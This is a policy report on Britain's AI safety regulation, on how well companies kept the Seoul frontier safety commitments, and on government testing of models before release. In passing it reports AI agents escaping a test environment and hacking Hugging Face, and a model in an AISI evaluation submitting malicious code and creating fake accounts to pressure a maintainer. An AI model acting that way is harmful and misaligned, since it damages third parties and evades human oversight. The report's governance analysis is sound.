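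Six months later, an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that the government believed most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use". This approach emphasises regulating those who use a model, such as banks or hospitals, whereas the manifesto had promised rules for the companies that build the most powerful models.

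No bill on those companies had appeared by October 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some rules on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power.

Pressure on the government grew after July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a September letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Writing to another committee later that month, Narayan (2026) said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

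In October, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. The comparison only partly supports his case, because those inspectors had a legal right to enter factories, whereas AISI has no right to enter a laboratory or test a model. The Cabinet Office also published his message to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The Seoul signatories had already promised this in 2024, but the government still could not make them do it.

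The government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control, and would look at how to identify and report near misses. These steps could help officials respond to an incident, but they would not give AISI access to a model before launch.

The most detailed criticism came in November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised AISI but warned that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Nor does such cooperation guarantee that a company will act when the government's assessment of a model is worse than the company's own. The ten gaps the MPs identified included the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to restrict or stop their release. In Abbott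 and colleagues' terms, the MPs wanted to add both obligation and delegation.

The British government decided to seek an international agreement first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government hopes to establish common standards through its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

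Reynolds has a point, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and Britain is a smaller market than the EU. Companies sometimes withhold products over regulation, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some new models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable rules there. But a British law could apply only to models sold in Britain, just as the EU's applies only to models sold in the EU, and require developers to let AISI test them before they go on sale. It would not have to control how a company in California trains a model.

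Such a law should do little to put off companies that already routinely give AISI their models before launch, unless they object to the penalties or to losing control over the terms. If companies would rather leave the British market than accept a legal duty to do this, the voluntary arrangement is less dependable than ministers have suggested.

Ministers could also legislate in stages. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a debate over whether to create a frontier AI regulator soon or leave it to a later bill, perhaps giving ministers temporary powers in the meantime. The institute wanted a clear timetable for any later bill.

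The G20 route may not produce binding rules either. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, so Britain could spend 2027 negotiating a text with no more legal force than the Bletchley Declaration. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a global convention on AI safety, which could create legal duties if states ratified it. But it wants the government to legislate at home in the short and medium term, without waiting for other countries.

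## Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework, the one Seoul promise with a deadline. Publishing is the easiest part, because a company could leave out much of the content specified in paragraphs I to VIII, or write a thorough framework and then ignore it. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a framework and check what it covers, but to find out whether the company follows it, they mostly have to rely on what the company chooses to reveal.

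### Who published a framework

| Position in late 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| No framework (6) | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

These groups come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents. A generous count would include IBM and Samsung and reach 14. But the signatories had promised a framework "focused on severe risks", and IBM's summary of its existing practices for governing AI is not one. Samsung's framework covers only on-device AI, which runs on products such as phones.

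None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and Mistral still had none. The index does not cover the other six companies that had no framework in late 2025. At most 18 of the 20 companies, including at most two of the three Chinese ones, had therefore published a framework by June 2026.

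Inflection can fairly argue in its defence that it has no frontier model, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit, although Inflection still signed the commitments. That defence is much weaker for Zhipu, because its models are only months behind the frontier.

Zhipu is also subject to Chinese rules that partly overlap with the Seoul commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that since 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment before launch. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also promised in December 2024 to assess models before releasing them. But the compulsory assessments mainly concern content, discrimination and security, and do not replace a published threshold for catastrophic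 risk or a plan for what to do when a model crosses it.

Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers of the largest models give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework. Mistral could satisfy the Commission with a confidential framework, but it promised at Seoul to make its framework public.

### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the 12 published frameworks in December 2025 and recorded which of nine common elements each contained. Seven of the elements correspond fairly closely to Seoul promises.

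| Seoul promise | Closest element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment (I) | When and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Set thresholds (II) | Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Explain mitigations (III) | Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | None |
| Explain mitigations (III) | Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
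| Hold back a dangerous model (IV) | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Stop developing it (IV) | Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Assign responsibility (VI) | Accountability | 12 | None |

In their main Seoul promise, the companies pledged "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not control, which most naturally means that they would stop both development and deployment. Only six of the 20 signatories had written conditions for stopping both into their frameworks: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five others had conditions for one or the other, and Cohere had conditions for neither.

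A company does not always breach the Seoul commitments when its framework lacks an element METR looked for. METR looked for thresholds based on a model's capabilities, for example, but the Seoul text allows other kinds. The elements METR did find also vary in strength. It counted OpenAI's statement that it does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also counted thresholds that xAI's framework says the company "may utilize".

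Only seven frameworks included plans for elicitation, without which a company may never discover that its model has crossed a threshold.

### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed assessment of the 12 frameworks is by Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored three areas, another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

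Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

| Area | What it covers | Median score | Score with the best existing commitments |
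|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding and modelling possible dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Deciding how much risk is acceptable and measuring it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks and what the public learns | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | All four areas | 18% | 54% |

The large gap in governance suggests companies could improve quickly, because good practices already exist and few companies have adopted them. For example, G42 had a risk committee of managers and promised annual outside audits, while most others promised neither. Risk analysis may be harder to improve, since even the best commitments in that area scored only 39%.

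Most frameworks were strongest on the procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, where 10 of the 12 companies scored at least 50%. The search for unknown risks was among the weakest parts, with nine companies scoring zero and none scoring more than 10%. Every company scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard that no AI company yet meets. It includes steps the signatories never promised to take, such as appointing a chief risk officer or hiring auditors, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. But some of the low scores concern the Seoul text. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, yet all 12 scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

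Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less on sharing information with governments and other companies, which the Seoul text also covers. Anthropic and G42 scored much higher. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard, and G42 promised more detailed information to the government of the United Arab Emirates.

The study has other limits. It scores what companies wrote, so a careful company with a terse framework could rank below a careless one with a detailed framework. It also measures whether a commitment exists, so a company can earn points for a threshold set too high to catch anything. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind because its wording was more explicit, but the Future of Life Institute's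 expert reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-minus.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The best-documented accusation of a broken Seoul promise concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025. Google said the model beat its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It called the release experimental, but anyone could use the model, and within days Google had offered it to hundreds of millions of free users without having published anything about safety tests.

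Developers usually publish this information in a model card, which describes how they built and tested a model. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card when the model left the experimental stage. Fortune (2025) reported six days later that the missing card also appeared to break Google's 2023 promise to the White House to report on its most powerful public models. The campaign group PauseAI says in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether AISI had tested the model.

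Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with a brief section on safety and no mention of outside testers. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with results of specific tests. Google reported "significant" improvements in the model's abilities in areas including hacking, but had not found them to be dangerous yet. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" for the first time, without naming them. Google published a longer report in late June.

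On 29 August PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they demanded that Google define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with dates.

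Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models underwent rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it, though most readers would take the statement to mean that AISI had tested the model before launch. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

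### Did Google break its promises?

PauseAI accused Google of violating the spirit of paragraph I and the explicit terms of paragraph VIII. Paragraph VII, on public transparency, is also relevant.

In paragraph I, Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google maintained that it had done so, and nobody has shown otherwise. The five-week wait for detailed results is some reason to suspect the tests were unfinished at launch, but Google could have finished them and been slow to write them up.

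In the same paragraph, companies commit only to considering outside test results "as appropriate", so launching the model before AISI had tested it was not a breach. But it fits badly with what ministers said companies had agreed at Bletchley.

Google's late report was poor practice but probably did not breach the wording of paragraph VII. Its best defence is that neither that paragraph nor the preamble sets a date for publishing safety results. Critics can fairly reply that people need a description of a model's dangers when they start using it. There is also a case for allowing a few weeks, since a launch-day deadline could encourage companies to rush their tests. Google could have avoided the dispute by announcing its own deadline in advance.

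The case under paragraph VIII is stronger. Companies promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders "such as governments" are involved in assessing the risks of their models. For five months Google did not say publicly whether any government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Paragraph VIII lacks paragraph VII's exception for commercially sensitive information, and Google eventually named AISI without any obvious harm.

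On the more natural reading of paragraph VIII, Google broke its promise until August and then kept it only partly, since it gave no dates for the tests. Google could argue that the paragraph requires only a general account of how it works with outsiders, not a list of testers for every model, and the wording allows this. However, a general account would not tell the public whether a government had tested the model they were using, which is the most useful thing a company could disclose under the paragraph.

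The "experimental" label is a poor excuse under any of these paragraphs, because a promise to do something before deployment means almost nothing if a company can offer a model to hundreds of millions of people without that counting as deployment.

### Other late or missing reports

xAI did worse than Google. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had still published no safety report by the end of August, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities in xAI's February draft framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August without giving a clear justification. Grok 4's results may have been the reason, but this has not been proven.

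OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from online sources, 22 days after launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The argument has some support in the Seoul text, but a company can exclude a lot by deciding for itself which of its models are at the frontier. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but safety researchers criticised its lack of detail.

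There is also evidence that a company held back a system. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic restricted the system, and in June 2026 it publicly released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5. This is close to what companies promised in paragraph IV for cases where mitigations are available, but it does not show whether they would keep the harder promise to abandon a model when mitigations are unavailable.

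### How companies rewrote the promise to stop

Several signatories have weakened their frameworks since publishing them, and some did not give the public explanation that the Seoul text requires.

xAI's changes between February and August 2025 were mostly small changes of wording with large effects. The draft said what the company "would" do, and the final version often said what it "may" do. xAI had planned to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, for instance, but later wrote only that it "may notify" them. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

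Google DeepMind broadened its framework in 2025 to cover manipulation and misaligned models, but made other parts vaguer. One threshold had covered models that could substantially speed up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The revised threshold compares the speed-up with unspecified "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". The most important addition allows it to justify releasing a model by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker wording.

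In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic removed the most prominent promise, its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. METR's *Published company policies* dates that version to February 2026 and lists four further versions since. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic would now consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's long published explanation of the change as an example of a company being open about a revision.

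By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute campaigned for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so it is not a neutral judge. In December 2025, before Anthropic's change, METR found conditions for halting development and deployment in all four companies' frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues, working from similar versions, found that most frameworks already used discretionary language about pausing. A company's framework could therefore include a condition for halting and still leave the company largely free to continue.

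Not every company has explained its revisions, but the main reason given in the frameworks is competition. If one company stops while its rivals release equally dangerous models, the public may be little safer, and the company that stopped has less influence over what happens next. Anthropic had already used a version of this argument in its May 2025 policy. Under that policy, it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

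This is a serious argument, particularly for a company that thinks its rivals are more careless, but it becomes circular when several companies use it. If Google DeepMind measures its risk against OpenAI's models, and OpenAI adjusts its safeguards to what Google DeepMind does, each can relax its standards because the other has. The Seoul commitments were partly a way out of this problem, because the leading companies made the same promise at the same time, but they included no way to check that the others were keeping it.

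Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed the option of a joint pause, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said he would support one too. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on several companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopping under the same verifiable terms. None of the companies promised to stop first, although the promise each had made in paragraph IV did not depend on what the others did.

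Whether the revisions break paragraph IV depends on how a company defines its thresholds. The preamble lets signatories change how they meet the commitments, but it does not clearly let them drop one. A company would break its promise if it judged a model's risks intolerable, could not reduce them, and continued because a rival was continuing. But the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds using any "relevant risk factors". A company could decide that a risk is intolerable only if its model makes the world much more dangerous than rival models already do. Matching a dangerous competitor would then never cross the threshold, and the company could claim to have kept its promise.

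### The record on the White House commitments

The Seoul signatories' record resembles companies' record on the promises they made to the White House from July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed by the end of 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what the question asked. Two researchers scored each company separately and initially agreed on about 76% of the answers. Vague wording in the commitments was a major cause of disagreement.

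The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The ten companies that also signed the Seoul commitments averaged 63%.

| Commitment or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average; eight companies scored zero |
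| Sharing information with governments | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point |
| Helping citizens understand AI | No company earned the point |

The low score for protecting weights may partly reflect secrecy, since describing defences in detail can help thieves. (The researchers also give an average of 22.9% for this commitment, but 17% fits the individual scores.) Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the second result, because a reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it.

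OpenAI and Anthropic earned their point for sharing information with governments by agreeing to let the American institute test their models. Google did not, even though it had given AISI Gemini Ultra, probably because the researchers counted only what companies had published. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half made no models that produce either and met the commitment by default.

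The 53% average for the White House promises and the 18% median for the Seoul frameworks measure different things. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for meeting a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies with nuclear operators and airlines. The gap therefore does not show that companies took the White House promises more seriously.

Because the promises were hard to check, Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has complied. They also suggest that companies report on each promise after a fixed period, such as six months. The Seoul signatories set no date for reporting whether they had followed their frameworks.

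## Which governments got access before release

From mid-2024, the UK's AISI usually tested the leading American companies' new models before release, though it had no legal right to do so. The US institute had written agreements with two of the companies. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers access to new models until American officials had examined them. A foreign government therefore needs the developer's consent to test a model before release and, in practice, the consent of the developer's home government.

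The public record is patchy because ministers refuse to say which models AISI has tested.

| Date | Model | Known government access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | AISI, before release | Voluntary |
| October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | AISI and the US institute, before release | Voluntary, with a written agreement on the US side |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | AISI and the US institute, before release | Voluntary, with a written agreement on the US side |
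| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | AISI, after release | Voluntary |
| April 2026 | Mythos (Anthropic) | AISI and American bodies, without a public release | Voluntary |
| 1 September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Not AISI | Apparently withheld at the White House's request |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | AISI, probably before release | Voluntary |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Reportedly not AISI | White House request |
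| 9 November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Unclear | Voluntary |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | AISI by 1 December, perhaps earlier | Voluntary |

### The first tests and the American agreements

Anthropic gave AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Three months earlier, it had launched models without AISI testing them first. AISI shared its results with the American institute under the memorandum that Donelan and Raimondo had signed in April. Governments had planned this kind of sharing at Bletchley, though among many more countries.

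In a 2024 TIME profile of Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, Perrigo reported that the institute had completed two tests with early access. One was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other was probably of Gemini Ultra, the only earlier case TIME later named.

The US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, says the agreements let the institute receive major new models from each company "prior to and following their public release". This is a much clearer promise than anything the two companies signed at Bletchley or Seoul. But the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which normally create no legal duty, and the word "major" left it unclear whether smaller releases were covered. The briefing also notes that the agreements did not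 provide for publishing information about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

An order that President Biden signed two days before the Bletchley summit required American companies training the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government, but not to hand over the models. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the institute after his administration renamed it CAISI.

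The British and American institutes jointly tested two models in late 2024. They tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October, and o1 before OpenAI released the full version on 5 December. Joint testing partly addresses Nick Clegg's complaint about jumping through hoops in every jurisdiction, since the company deals with two governments at once. The institutes published their reports on 19 November and 18 December, four weeks after the first release and almost two weeks after the second. They also cautioned that they had limited time for the tests.

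### Mythos in April 2026

AISI's access was less reliable in 2025, when Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the launch. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, which it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking abilities. AISI was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

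AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after the announcement. It would have struggled to set up the tests, run them and write up the results in that time, so it probably had the model earlier. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners but not to the public, so whether this counts as pre-deployment testing depends on what "deployment" means.

Nine of the eleven governments behind the Bletchley testing statement got no access to Mythos. They could read AISI's public report, but the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

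Funding helps explain AISI's position. The New York Times reports that the institute has £360 million of government backing, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The first figure appears to cover several years and the second only one, but the gap is still large. Developers also benefit from the tests, since they in effect get skilled attackers for free. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the newspaper that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back.

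Even AISI could only use the models. Its researchers do not learn how the companies train and build their leading models. That information would include some of what Haydn Belfield wanted companies to disclose before training starts.

### The American framework of August 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to design a system for examining models before release (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

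A developer can first ask whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying and helps protect government networks, decides this using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers get a similar one.

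The order's window of up to 30 days falls before a model's release to the trusted partners, which may be much earlier than its public release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) instead describes the window as falling before public release. Under the order, the government could see a model like Mythos before anyone else outside the company. But "up to" sets no minimum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms.

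The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that it still allowed companies to release powerful models, JURIST reports. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) puts more weight on the institutions the order created. It calls the order voluntary "in form", but describes the NSA's classified tests and the review period as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Both descriptions are fair, since the government set up a way to test models early but has no power under the order to require those tests.

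The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. The framework covers only cyberattacks, and the government invites companies to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House had not published the framework, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start, according to Wang (2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

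There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposed that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models and leave the final decision to the agencies. It also wanted public criteria for choosing trusted partners, since a company that gets a powerful model early gains an advantage over one that does not.

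The Congressional Research Service noted that the framework could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. In the first two cases the model would never enter the process, and the public could not tell which had happened because the definition is classified.

The framework shares Bletchley's idea that a government should be able to examine a model before it spreads, but differs in most other respects. The Bletchley participants planned to build shared methods and pass results to countries where a model would be deployed. The executive order gives foreign governments no role, and Trump's officials designed it largely to protect American networks. Three days after signing it, Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their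 staff, so the government would be preparing to use a model while testing it for danger.

CAISI has little formal influence over this process, and the order does not mention it. Officials must consult its parent body, NIST, on the design of the framework, but the NSA does not have to consult NIST when deciding which models qualify. The order did not cancel CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it gave the leading role in testing models for hacking ability to an intelligence agency rather than to CAISI, the civilian institute that was AISI's established partner.

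### The export controls of June 2026

The tests were voluntary, but the US government used compulsion for other purposes. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in June it temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively banned foreign users from both. Bloomberg described the ban as covering any foreign national, which on its face included British officials. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports the objection that the limits put people defending computer networks at a disadvantage.

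The government later lifted the controls, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes one of those tests, a cyber evaluation in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. No real-world harm resulted, and AISI has since tightened its security. When American officials restricted access in September, they gave a reason other than this incident, though the incident could also have made a developer more cautious about lending AISI its next model.

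Under the June controls, the US could stop Anthropic from supplying a model to foreigners, although no general law required the company to submit the model for testing. AISI could not demand the model or overrule an American ban.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic launched its next model on 1 September in two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5.1, which blocks many requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5.1 allows more of them, and Anthropic limited it to vetted users. The company said the model had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any it had released.

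AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before launch. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it, while giving access to comparable American organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls this the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI, but that overlooks the models Anthropic released in March 2024. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged the lack of access, though ministers had usually been unwilling to say that much about a particular model.

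In practice, AISI lost testing time because it could use only the public version, starting on launch day. It also lost access to a version with fewer safeguards, which would have made it easier to measure what the model can do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes AISI evaluations of whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. Companies normally publish system cards at launch, so AISI probably had access to GPT-6 Astra before release.

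On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request covered the models released that week. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

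The White House's request for a US review before British testing came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Reuters also gave this reason in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies" and that this had been US policy with every new frontier model.

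The request may also explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with it so far. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". It therefore seems more likely that Anthropic was waiting for permission than that it had fallen out with AISI. But the reports do not date the request, so Anthropic may have decided before receiving it.

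GPT-6 Astra is harder to reconcile with the official's claim about every new model. American officials could have finished their review before AISI began, which would fit a policy of testing first. They might also have cared less about AISI's tests of behaviour and monitoring than about tests of hacking. Or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

The American argument has some force, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous in the wrong hands, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But Britain runs much of the same software, so its hospitals and banks needed the warning as well. Britain is also a Five Eyes ally, and AISI had already tested the original Mythos. The US could still have gone first. If it had taken two weeks and AISI the next two, both could have finished before launch, provided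 the companies waited. The reports suggest the companies released the September models without letting AISI test them first.

The US could also claim to be following the Bletchley testing statement, which limits each government's role to models developed in its own country. But making Britain's testers wait fits poorly with the statement's plan to share results.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. American developers could again give AISI models before release without coming into conflict with the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account carried by The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models,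 a firmer demand than anything in the August framework.

Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, describes the reversal as a big win for Britain. It restored the old position, in which companies can choose whether to share a model with AISI. Nothing in the reports suggests that the US promised not to repeat the request. Meanwhile, the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation, which Butcher expected to lead to a fight.

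### The November releases

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four weeks after the reported reversal. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through the company's recently expanded vetting programmes. This policy is more open than Mythos 5.1's was at launch. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR also reported on Mythos 5.2's abilities. It is unclear whether AISI received the model before release.

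There is better evidence that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was working with OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and two weeks later AISI published the results of a hacking test on it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers cannot do that, so OpenAI must have given AISI special access by the end of November. AISI may well have had the model before the launch, since two weeks is a short time for such a test, but it does not say when it got access.

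A private tester was more forthcoming. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the full timetable for its tests of the model's biological abilities:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives the model |
| 30 October | It sends OpenAI its first findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions close to the one it will launch |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
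| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio had the model 22 days before release and tested versions with different safeguards, including one that OpenAI never released. An early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading screening, and OpenAI replaced it with a version that refused them all. If SecureBio had received the model two days before launch, OpenAI would have had little time to make that change.

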